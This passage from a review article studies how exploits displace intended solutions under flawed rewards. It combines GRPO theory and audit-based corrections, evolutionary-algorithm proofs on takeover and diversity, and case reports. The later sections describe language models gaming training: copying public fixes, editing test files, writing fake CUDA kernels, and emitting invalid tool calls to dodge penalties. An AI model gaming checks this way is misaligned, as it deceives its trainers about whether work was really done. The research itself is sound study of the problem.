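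- **40% correct, 40% exploits, 20% rejected.** Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. The hacked share rose from 61.2% to 99.5%.

Each mixture had as many correct demonstrations as exploits, but both models already produced more exploits than correct answers when GRPO began. The runs therefore show that common exploits can take over quickly, but do not test whether a rare one would.

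### Correcting training with audits

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose adds the missing information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample responses as usual and audit some of the accepted ones.
2. Use the exploits found to estimate the direction that would make exploits more likely. If audits cover a quarter of accepted responses, each exploit found counts four times.
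3. Remove the part of that direction that would also change acceptance. This step is called projection.
4. Subtract the result from the GRPO update.

Because p is the sum of p_G and p_H, a correction that leaves the growth of p alone must add to correct answers whatever it takes from exploits. The theorem behind the method requires audits to cover every exploit the model produces, and the correction to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards exploits. The experiment relaxed the coverage requirement. These are the results for the first mixture:

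| Accepted responses audited | Correct / exploits, with projection | Correct / exploits, without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% / 1.7% | 98.4% / 1.2% |
| Half | 93.9% / 5.2% | 97.2% / 1.9% |
| A quarter | 95.2% / 4.4% | 96.1% / 3.4% |

The projected correction with full auditing also worked on the second mixture, reaching 98.1% correctness. Projection sped up early improvement. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. Projection gave no advantage by the end, so the correctness labels seem to account for most of the improvement.

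That is unsurprising with full auditing, because subtracting the gradient of p_H from the gradient of p leaves the gradient of p_G, which a verifier that rejected exploits would have supplied. A trainer with all those labels could simply set the exploits' reward to zero, but the experiment does not include that comparison. The quarter-audit result is more useful because it took an average of only 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. But those audits were random, so every kind of exploit could eventually be audited.

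Some exploits need more frequent correct checking than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that accepted certain wrong answers. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step mostly solved the problem when the faulty one had made progress stall, but they needed the correct verifier at every second step when correctness had collapsed.

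### How far the assumptions hold

Real verifiers do reject some correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average. Exploits can therefore earn more reward than correct answers. For example, if passing earns a reward of 1, an exploit that always passes earns 0.1 more on average than a correct answer that passes 90% of the time.

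A model can sometimes learn to avoid such rejections. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still improved, but later.

Whether exploits pass consistently also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that make random mistakes and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. In its model, which resembles the replicator equation, correct answers eventually dominate whenever the verifier accepts them more often than wrong ones. The two results are compatible because random mistakes don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and a random 30% of wrong ones, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average and a correct one earns 0.9. An exploit that always passes earns 1, however rarely the verifier errs overall.

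The language model in Moya and colleagues' experiment had learned the exploit from demonstrations, but exploits can come to dominate a model's answers without them. In one run by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. It ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi.

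With other trigger phrases, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether it tended to appear with correct answers. Less common phrases spread if they went with correct answers and faded away if they went with wrong ones. This fits the formula for the hacked share, in which hack bias is small when exploits are rare, so leakage determines whether the share grows or shrinks.

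The verifier can also be changed. In controlled training runs, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026) eliminated shortcuts by also testing answers on logically equivalent versions of each problem. This is consistent with the three limits, because a stricter verifier adds new information about correctness.

Assuming exact gradient flow is a smaller concern in the experiments, since the language model behaved as predicted with sampled gradients and ordinary optimizer steps. But the theory leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives some prompts more weight than others. Gupta and Joshi consider the field's largest gap to be the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates.

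A flawed verifier does not always let wrong answers take over. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on a public set of Python problems with about three tests each, and compared them with models trained with about a hundred extra tests per problem. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps in any of three model families. In the main family, the models trained with the weak tests were only 0.2 percentage points less accurate on new problems.

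About half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests in that family were actually wrong, but they looked like honest attempts and shared no obvious trick. If the updates that favour wrong programs are nearly the same as those that favour correct ones, s_H and s_G are nearly equal, and the formula predicts that the hacked share will barely change. Zhang did not measure those gradients, so this explanation remains untested.

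## Proofs about extinction and survival in evolving populations

A finite population can lose the last copy of a behaviour, which cannot happen in the replicator equation, and then only a chance mutation can bring it back. Theorems from runtime analysis, which studies how long evolutionary algorithms take, show how such losses happen and which methods prevent them.

### Takeover by selection and by chance

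Takeover time measures how fast selection alone can fill a population with copies of its best individual. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds until every member is such a copy, starting from a single copy. Goldberg and Deb (1991) introduced the measure in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and calculated it for several kinds of selection.

One of these is tournament selection. The algorithm draws s individuals at random, copies the best of them into the next generation, and repeats this until the new generation is full. An inferior individual gets through only if all s entrants are inferior. An inferior share of Q therefore becomes Q^s after one generation, on average, and Q to the power s^t after t generations. In a population of size μ, the inferior share starts at (μ−1)/μ. It falls to 1/μ after approximately

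t* = [ln μ + ln(ln μ)] / ln s

generations. For μ = 100, the numerator is 4.61 + 1.53 = 6.13. Takeover needs about 8.8 generations with tournaments of two and 4.4 with tournaments of four. With tournaments of two, the best individual's descendants make up 47% of the population after six generations and 92% after eight.

The formula does not include the size of the best individual's advantage, because the highest scorer wins a tournament however small its lead. Under proportionate selection, where individuals get copies in proportion to their scores, an individual that scores 50% more than the rest would need about 23 generations to go from 1 copy to 99, and one that scores 1% more would need about 920. Under tournament selection, both would need about nine.

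These figures are averages. In the first generation, a single best individual has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never being drawn for any of the 100 tournaments of two, in which case it is lost.

Chance can also eliminate a type that is no worse than its rivals, which is called drift. Suppose 50 individuals are of type A and 50 of type B, both equally fit, and each step copies one random individual and discards another. The number of As is as likely to rise as to fall, but once it reaches 0 it stays there. One type always takes over eventually, and each type's chance of doing so equals its initial share. From an even split this takes about 6,900 steps on average, or 69 generations of 100 copies each. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes a "noise takeover time" to measure this effect.

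Mutation can restore diversity, but perhaps not fast enough. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) argues that every improvement in fitness reduces diversity, so the important factor is how quickly diversity recovers between improvements. It cites an earlier analysis showing that populations without selection can lose diversity much faster than they gain it.

### Two equal peaks

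Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues, in *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*, compared several diversity-preserving methods on a simple function with two peaks. Sudholt restates the later theorems for a version called TwoMax, in which the peaks are equally high. A string of n bits scores its number of ones or zeros, whichever is larger. With n = 100, a string with 70 ones scores 70, and so does a string with 30 ones. The peaks are the all-ones and all-zeros strings, which both score 100, and the task is to find both.

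Sudholt's basic algorithm, usually written (μ+1), keeps a population of μ strings, and a mutated copy of one can replace the lowest-scoring string. A new population has about half its strings on each of the two branches, the slopes that lead to the peaks. But one branch usually dies out before any of its strings reaches its peak.

The proof starts when the first string reaches a peak. Suppose n = 1,000, μ = 20, and that peak is all-zeros. The string now outscores everything on the other branch. Whenever mutation leaves it unchanged, which happens 37% of the time, the algorithm adds an exact copy and discards one of the lowest-scoring strings. With j copies present, the next one arrives after about 2.7μ/j new strings. These waits add up to about 190 new strings before the copies fill the population.

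The other branch has to reach all-ones within that time. Even if every string on it were one bit short, only about one mutation in 2,700 would flip exactly that bit, so the chance of success is at most about 7%. After the takeover, a single mutation would have to flip all 1,000 bits, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

Equally high peaks don't protect the slower branch, because the algorithm compares strings by their current scores, not by the scores they might reach later. One branch is usually slightly ahead, so the lowest-scoring strings mostly belong to the other. Sudholt's theorem shows that if the population size grows more slowly than n/log n, the probability of finding both peaks within n^(n−1) steps tends to zero as n grows.

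### Methods for keeping both peaks

The table gives the proven results for the (μ+1) algorithm with different methods added. Where a method works, the expected number of strings evaluated is O(μ n log n), so it grows no faster than a constant times μ n log n. A search with a single string needs on the order of n log n evaluations to find one peak.

| Method | Finds both peaks? | Population size | What the user must supply |
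|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | Grows more slowly than n/log n | Nothing |
| Ban on duplicate strings | Almost never | Grows more slowly than √n | Nothing |
| Ban on equal scores | Almost never | Any polynomial size | Nothing |
| Deterministic crowding | With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) | Any polynomial size | Nothing |
| Fitness sharing | Always | At least 3 | A distance based on the number of ones, and a radius |
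| Clearing | Always | At least κn²/4 | A distance, a radius and a capacity κ |

The ban on duplicates rejects a new string if the population already contains it. This stops all-zeros from multiplying, but its near-copies can still spread. With n = 1,000, 1,000 strings differ from all-zeros by one bit. Each scores 999, and they can fill the population as easily as copies of all-zeros could.

The ban on equal scores is stricter. A new string replaces any existing string with the same score, so the population can hold only one string per score. A string with 90 ones and a string with 90 zeros have the same score, so the two branches compete for each score. The branch that reaches its peak first usually wins because it can also fill lower scores by moving downhill. With n = 100, a string with 9 ones can reach a score of 90 by flipping any of its 91 zeros, while a string with 89 ones, climbing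 the other branch, must flip one of only 11 zeros. The two peaks also have the same score, so the population can't hold both at once. Sudholt therefore counts a run as successful if the population and the newest string together include both, but the method still fails.

Under deterministic crowding, a new string competes only with its own parent and replaces it if it scores at least as well. The population then consists of μ separate lineages, each equally likely to end at either peak. The chance that all of them end at the same peak is 2^(1−μ), which is 50% for two strings and 0.2% for ten. The drawback is that the algorithm divides its evaluations among μ separate searches, and progress in one lineage does not help the others.

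Another version, restricted tournament selection, needs a distance measure because each new string competes with the most similar of w randomly drawn members. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022) prove in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* that it finds both peaks with high probability if w is at least 2.5μ ln n. For μ = n = 100, that means about 1,150 draws for every new string. If w is too small, the nearest member drawn may come from the other branch, and one branch can take over. When members are drawn without replacement, w = μ is enough.

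Competition between similar individuals doesn't lead to good solutions if selection is too weak. In probabilistic crowding, parent and offspring also compete, but each survives with a probability proportional to its score. An offspring that scores 71 beats a parent that scores 70 only 50.4% of the time. Such weak selection avoids takeover, but *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) proves that the method doesn't find solutions that score significantly higher than random strings, even in exponential time.

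Fitness sharing reduces the score of strings that have many similar neighbours. The shared score of string x is

f(x) / Σ sh(x, y), with sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ)

where f is the ordinary score, the sum runs over the whole population including x, d is the difference in the number of ones, and σ is n/2. With n = 100, suppose there are two copies of all-zeros and one string with 60 ones. The copies share their score and get 50 each, while the third string is too far away to share and keeps its 60. Selection therefore discards a string that has reached a peak and keeps one that is still climbing.

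That protection can fail in a population of two. If one string has 20 ones and the other 52, they score 80 and 52 but are close enough for sharing to lower both scores. When the first string produces a copy of itself, the two copies get 33.9 each and the other string gets 30.2, so the other string dies out. Sudholt reports that a population of two ends up at a single peak more than half the time. With three or more, strings near a peak eventually push the weakest one back down the slope and over to the other branch. Producing several offspring at once can also make the algorithm lose a peak, and with two strings and two offspring per round it almost always does. Another variant chooses whole populations by their total shared score, which works even with two strings. But for 20 parents and 20 offspring, it would have to consider about 138 billion possible populations.

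Clearing lets the best κ strings within each radius σ keep their scores and sets the others' scores to zero. The winners stay in the population, while the others mutate without any pressure to improve. With σ = n/2, these zero-score strings can drift from a peak across the valley until one reaches the other branch. *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) proves that a population of κn²/4 is enough. For κ = 1 and n = 100, that is 2,500 strings, compared with ten for crowding at 99.8% reliability.

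Drift explains why clearing needs a large population. The winner keeps producing young descendants that resemble it, and in a small population these repeatedly replace older, more distant strings. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt prove that clearing fails with at most n/(4 log³ n) strings if κ is 1 and the population has recently evolved from one peak. That limit is less than one string even at n = 1,000, so the result has little practical use. They conjecture that a population proportional to n is enough.

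An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange solutions. In Sudholt's example, the search looks for a route that uses every edge once in a network of two loops joined at a point. It takes a wrong turn at the junction with probability 1/3, and then needs on the order of m⁴ steps instead of m³ to finish, where m is the number of edges. If five islands reach the junction independently, all five go wrong with probability only 1/243. If they exchange solutions too often, the first island to reach the junction spreads its choice to the others, and most of the benefit disappears. But in a problem with many such decisions in a row, independent islands fail and occasional exchange is essential, because it replaces solutions that have gone wrong.

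On TwoMax, isolated islands with one string each would behave like deterministic crowding. If the islands exchanged their best strings, the first string to reach a peak would replace every string still climbing. In a one-way ring of 20 islands, its copies would reach every island within 19 exchanges, so the ring only delays takeover.

### How the measure of difference decides what survives

The same two strings can be nearly identical under one measure and far apart under another. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ. These are three pairs of six-bit strings on TwoMax:

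| Pair | Hamming distance | Difference in number of ones | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000001 and 000010 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 000001 and 111110 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 000000 and 000001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who wants both peaks must keep both strings in the second pair, which are on opposite branches. A ban on equal scores discards one of them. A ban on duplicates keeps both, but also allows many variations like the first pair. Comparing strings by their number of ones distinguishes the branches and treats the first pair as the same.

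Clearing with a radius of 1 shows how much this choice matters. If distance means the difference in the number of ones, there are n + 1 niches, or groups of strings that count as similar. A population of (n + 1)κ can keep winners in all of them, and Covantes Osuna and Sudholt prove that it finds both peaks in expected time O(μ n log n). With Hamming distance, each niche contains a single string, so clearing amounts to the ban on duplicates, and it fails unless the population is large. The successful measure works because it already reflects how TwoMax assigns scores. On a less familiar problem, somebody has to know which differences matter before the search starts. (Novelty search and MAP-Elites, two methods that make difference part of the goal, also depend on this choice.)

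### Problems that reverse the ranking

The ban on equal scores performs worst on TwoMax and best on the function Balance. A string solves Balance when its first half is all ones. The score depends mainly on the length of the run of ones at the start of that half. The second half contributes a little, with ones and zeros rewarded alternately. If the second half becomes at least seven-eighths ones or at least seven-eighths zeros, the string enters a trap, where its score jumps but falls to zero if the first half gets close to all ones.

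With n = 160, a string with five leading ones and a balanced second half scores 840. A string with the same start inside a trap scores 128,000, and a full solution scores 4,096,000. The trap is like an exploit in that a string scores more by leaving the path to the solution, but the solution still has the highest score.

Deterministic crowding doesn't help here because each lineage climbs independently, and almost every lineage ends up in a trap if the rewards for the second half alternate slowly enough. Banning equal scores works because a trap contains a limited number of different scores, so trapped strings can fill only that many places in the population. At n = 160, the proof requires a population of at least 137. Sudholt also describes a combination of fitness sharing and crowding with two strings, which solves Balance quickly about half the time but can get stuck permanently.

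The ranking changes again on Jump, where the search has to cross a valley to reach a single best string. Recombining two different strings helps it cross, so even a little variety is useful. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) reports an experiment where crossing the valley took a four-bit jump. Fitness sharing reduced the average running time the most, and deterministic crowding reduced it by less. The bans on duplicates, which fail on TwoMax, also helped. But raising the mutation rate worked better than four of the diversity-preserving methods.

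### If the exploit has the higher peak

TwoMax has no exploit that outscores the intended solution, so its theorems cannot show that a method would protect a lower peak. We can still make a prediction from the method's rules. Suppose solutions are strings of n = 100 bits, the intended solution is all ones and scores 90, and an exploit is all zeros and scores 100. Near each peak, the score falls by one point for every changed bit.

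The basic algorithm would discard the intended solution once enough strings scored above 90. A ban on duplicates would not prevent this, since there are 100 different strings one bit from the exploit and 4,950 two bits from it. A ban on equal scores would also fail, because a string ten bits from the exploit scores 90 and can take the intended solution's place.

Deterministic crowding would keep an intended solution once a lineage had reached it, because an offspring could replace it with an exploit only by flipping at least 90 bits at once. But a lineage has to reach it first. If only 1% of starting points lead to the intended peak, ten lineages have a 9.6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 299 lineages. If mutation leads almost every lineage to the exploit, as it leads them into the traps in Balance, crowding has no intended solution to preserve.

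Fitness sharing would keep the lower peak if enough copies of the exploit had to split its score. A lone intended solution scoring 90 would survive in a population of three. If it scored only 5, it would survive only alongside more than 20 copies of the exploit, because 20 copies would get 5 each. This assumes that the distance measure separates the two solutions completely. If it treats them as similar, they share a score and the exploit has the advantage.

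Clearing has the strongest proof for unequal peaks. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt show that its guarantee holds when two opposite peaks have different heights and slopes, provided that each string's score depends on the nearer peak. The height of the exploit's peak doesn't matter because copies of the exploit cannot win in the intended solution's niche. A clearing radius that covers both peaks would remove this protection, since the exploit would then clear the intended solution.

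Islands that exchange their best strings would lose the lower peak. When the exploit arrived, it would replace the intended solution even on an island that had already found it.

Experiments partly support these predictions. In *Empirical Analysis of Diversity-preserving Mechanisms on Example Landscapes for Multimodal Optimisation*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) compared nine methods on functions with 2 to 64 randomly placed peaks, using strings of 100 bits and populations of 100. When all peaks were equally high, deterministic crowding, restricted tournament selection and clearing usually found every peak on functions with up to 16. When heights differed, they found at least half of the peaks on functions with up to eight, but fewer than half on functions with 16 or more. The basic algorithm and the two bans rarely found more than one peak.

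Covantes Osuna and Sudholt suggest that the better methods drop low peaks after finding higher ones. That is unlikely to explain all the losses under crowding, where a lineage can hardly leave a peak far from the others. More of the lineages probably started on the slopes of higher peaks, since those slopes cover more of the search space in these functions.

Fitness sharing did much worse than expected from its theorem for TwoMax. The experiment had to use Hamming distance, because the number of ones in a string is a poor guide to which of several random peaks it is near. Strings gathered around a peak and apparently kept one another from reaching it.

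In another test, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt started all 32 strings at one of two equally high peaks. Only clearing could reach the second peak when it was far away. Clearing might therefore recover an intended solution after an exploit has taken over, whereas crowding can only protect a solution that is still present. But clearing would also keep the exploit, and anyone who then chose the highest-scoring string would choose the exploit.

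## Case reports of exploits replacing intended solutions

The theorems suggest that a search will often drop an intended solution when it can reach a higher-scoring exploit, but they concern bit strings and functions that are easy to analyse. Much of the evidence for evolved programs and simulated creatures consists of stories. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32. The accounts are first-hand because the scientists behind each story became co-authors. Some describe legitimate solutions that nobody expected, but many describe a search that scored well without doing what its designers wanted.

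### Evolved programs and creatures

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources. This kind of experiment has no separate fitness function, because organisms that replicate faster leave more copies. Performing certain tasks sped up replication. Ofria wanted to hold the replication rate constant to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so the system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

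Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which alerted Ofria to a problem. The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated faster than their parents in the main environment. Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but the rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, and one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

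In a second case, one variant's exploit changed the scores of the whole population. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it, and usually scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. In one set of experiments, it instead scored each variant by how closely its output matched the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, but manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the files when it ran, and once the files were missing, the scoring function gave full marks to every variant, including those that hadn't inherited the exploit. Because all variants then had the same score, selection could no longer favour a program that worked.

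GenProg also "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list counts as correctly ordered. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs in these cases.

Peter Krcah's simulated creatures show how correcting a score can open another loophole. Krcah bred them to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that did not move. If a creature's weight is evenly spread, its centre of gravity is at half its height, so the jumper's peaks at about 14.5 cm and any tower taller than 29 cm scores more by standing still.

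Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. Watching them revealed that they had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. The account does not include whether a third score solved the problem.

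Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Networks scored well by eating food and leaving poison, and the researchers changed which objects were edible in each generation so that networks could not evolve to know the answer from birth. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. The researchers easily fixed this by putting the objects in random order.

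Lehman and colleagues suggest that exploits often replace the intended behaviour because they are simpler. A network needs only a trace of the last reward to eat every second object, so mutation can probably produce that behaviour long before it produces a network that learns.

Changing the score does not always produce the intended behaviour. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

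### Language models in laboratory training

Laboratories often train coding models on real bugs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the code from before the fix and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The real fix is usually public, so the model can also succeed by finding and copying it.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes such an exploit. Before training, the team removed the known leaks, such as links from the code to its online repository. Late in training, the model began to restore those links or download the repository with other commands. The model needed the internet to install packages and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that combined a repository address with a network tool, and showed the model a message explaining the block. They then read through the model's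 attempts and found that the exploit had effectively disappeared.

The Qwen Team attributes the exploit's late appearance to the model's growing ability. But an exploit that started out very rare and spread steadily would also seem absent for most of a run. The report gives no early frequencies that could distinguish the two explanations.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper from the same team, does give exploit frequencies. It compares two training runs of the model Qwen-Turbo. In one run, a monitor penalized attempts that matched known exploits, such as looking up the original fix, while the other had no such penalty. The table shows results on three collections of software bugs. A pass is "clean" if the monitor found no exploit, and the remaining passes make up the hacked share.

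| Test set | No penalty: all passes | No penalty: clean passes | No penalty: hacked share | With penalty: all passes | With penalty: clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 53% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 32% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 38% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On average, the model trained without the penalty passes about 8 percentage points more often, but its clean pass rate is 20 points lower. The clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high. This is unusually direct evidence that exploits displaced intended solutions, because the team tracked the intended solutions throughout the run.

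The monitor that supplied the penalty also produced these figures, so any attempt whose exploit it didn't detect was counted as clean. The team reduced this risk by regularly reviewing attempts and adding new exploits to the monitor's list. The comparison also doesn't show whether the unpenalized model had lost the ability to fix the bugs, or could still have fixed them if copying had been impossible.

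A separate audit of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on training tasks suggests which exploits were likely to spread. About 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 72% of those that retrieved a copy of the solution and 47% of those that tampered with the tests. These exploits appeared in 4.3% and 3.7% of attempts, respectively. Under the replicator equation, retrieving solutions would become more common and tampering with tests less common. This prediction is rough because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and a model may use some exploits mainly on harder problems.

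*Kevin* (2025) proposes an explanation for why exploits spread particularly on hard problems. In this project, models learned to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to replace existing PyTorch code. A small model often copied or called the PyTorch code instead. When a model cannot write a correct kernel, exploits are likely to be the only attempts that earn a reward, and normalizing the scores then reinforces them disproportionately. In a GRPO group of 16, a lone passing exploit has an advantage of +3.87. If eight legitimate attempts also passed, its advantage would be only +0.88.

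The team's switch to a more capable model fits this explanation, but it did not remove the problem. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, the stronger model converted only the simple operations and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that still used PyTorch's operators.

### Exploits that avoid a penalty

An exploit can also spread because it avoids low scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two examples from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours.

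Cursor's Composer issues tool calls, which are commands to read files or run programs. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other example, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a response without edits could not be penalized for bad code. Composer increasingly asked the user questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores higher. The company noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilize it.

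Cursor found this exploit by tracking how often the model behaved as intended. A list of forbidden actions would not have caught it, because designers sometimes want the model to ask clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues do not say how often Composer issued broken calls, or how they established that it did so mainly on tasks it was likely to fail.

### When changing the reward comes too late

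In the evolutionary cases, a change to the score took effect on the next run. A rewarded habit can be harder to remove from language models, because one model's outputs can become training data for its successors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in which several generations of models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often.

OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for that personality favoured answers containing words for creatures, such as goblins and gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other output. During training, creature words became more common in answers with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion in answers without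 it. OpenAI had used some of the models' outputs as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words more often than its predecessor, even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them. The verbal habit probably displaced very little of value, so this is weak evidence about the loss of intended solutions, but it does show that a rewarded behaviour can spread to situations where nobody rewarded it.

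### How common is displacement?

A call for surprising stories cannot measure how often searches go wrong, because people whose experiments went as planned have nothing to send. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless take the number and variety of the stories they received as a sign that surprises are common. They also note that researchers usually fix the fault and publish only the final, successful experiment, so most exploits never reach the literature. They suggest a survey of practitioners, which would at least include people with nothing surprising to report.

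Laboratory reports more often include percentages, but these measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, says that a sound report of reward hacking should state what it counts, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers identified exploits, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Few of the reports here meet that standard. For instance, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, but without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether the word was still rare after the increase.

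*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often coding models used various exploits before the team added defences. The models read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. These figures don't measure how much reward the exploits earned. In the Qwen audit, 21% of attempts included a search of the project's history, but these attempts passed slightly less often than average.

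*Maco-RL* (2026) also found models copying fixes from project histories and from leftover copies of the code. Several teams report the same exploit, so it is unlikely to be specific to one system. But they all built tasks from existing software, and other kinds of training may not have this loophole.

Exploits do not always replace intended solutions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two models after repeatedly searching for and closing loopholes in the training tasks. Detected exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. However, in separate runs without a grader to rank the quality of passing code, audits found a growing number of workarounds that a count of copied answers would not include, such as hiding errors and relaxing input checks.

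Many reports also omit how common the intended solution was before the exploit appeared. Krcah's account at least shows that jumping creatures had evolved under the original score, and the Qwen Team measured clean passes during training. The small model in *Kevin* often couldn't write a correct kernel, so its exploits may mostly have replaced failed attempts. Such exploits may still keep the intended solution from developing, but that differs from replacing a solution the model already had. To tell the two apart, researchers need to count exploits and intended solutions from the start, which they can do by planting a loophole.

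## Experiments with evolving populations

A controlled experiment can run the same search many times under different rules for what survives. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested an extreme rule, under which the score plays no part in deciding which candidates reproduce. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones:

1. Choose a description of behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where the robot ended up.
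2. Run each candidate and record its behaviour.
3. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed new candidates from the most novel ones, and stop when one reaches the goal.

If k is 3 and a robot's nearest neighbours ended up 1, 2 and 3 units away, its novelty is their average, 2. As more robots end up in the same place, their novelty falls towards zero, so no behaviour can take over the population by multiplying. The archive also lowers the novelty of robots that end up in places the search has already explored.

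Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer simulated robots through two mazes. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and ran each method 40 times with a limit of 250,000 evaluations per run. Both methods always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the fitness-driven search about 56,000. In the harder maze, dead ends lie close to the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal to reach it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 runs, the fitness-driven search in 3, and a search that chose parents at random in 4. Novelty search also did better than the fitness-driven search at evolving a two-legged walker.

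The fitness-driven search failed even though it included a method for preserving diversity. Both searches used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks, gradually adds to them, and protects those with unusual structures from competition. But networks with very different structures can steer a robot into the same dead end, so protecting variety in structure did not produce enough variety in behaviour.

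A dead end in this maze is a trap like those in Balance, and the goal still has the highest score. An exploit that outscores the intended solution is a different problem. Novelty search would favour neither the exploit nor the intended solution, and someone still has to recognize the solution when it appears. If a flawed test is used to recognize it, the search stops at the first candidate that passes, which may be an exploit.

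The advantage of novelty search also depends on limits to what a candidate can do. When Lehman and Stanley opened the harder maze's outer wall, robots could wander into empty space, where they could always end up somewhere new. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the fitness-driven search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Computer programs can be wrong in an almost unlimited number of ways, so a search that rewards every new kind of output could have the same problem.

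Lehman and Stanley note that the measure of behaviour also has to suit the task, just as a fitness function does. If it recorded only how far east a robot ended up, a robot at the goal would count as identical to one in a dead end directly south of it. Trivial variations would count as new if the measure recorded every small wheel movement.

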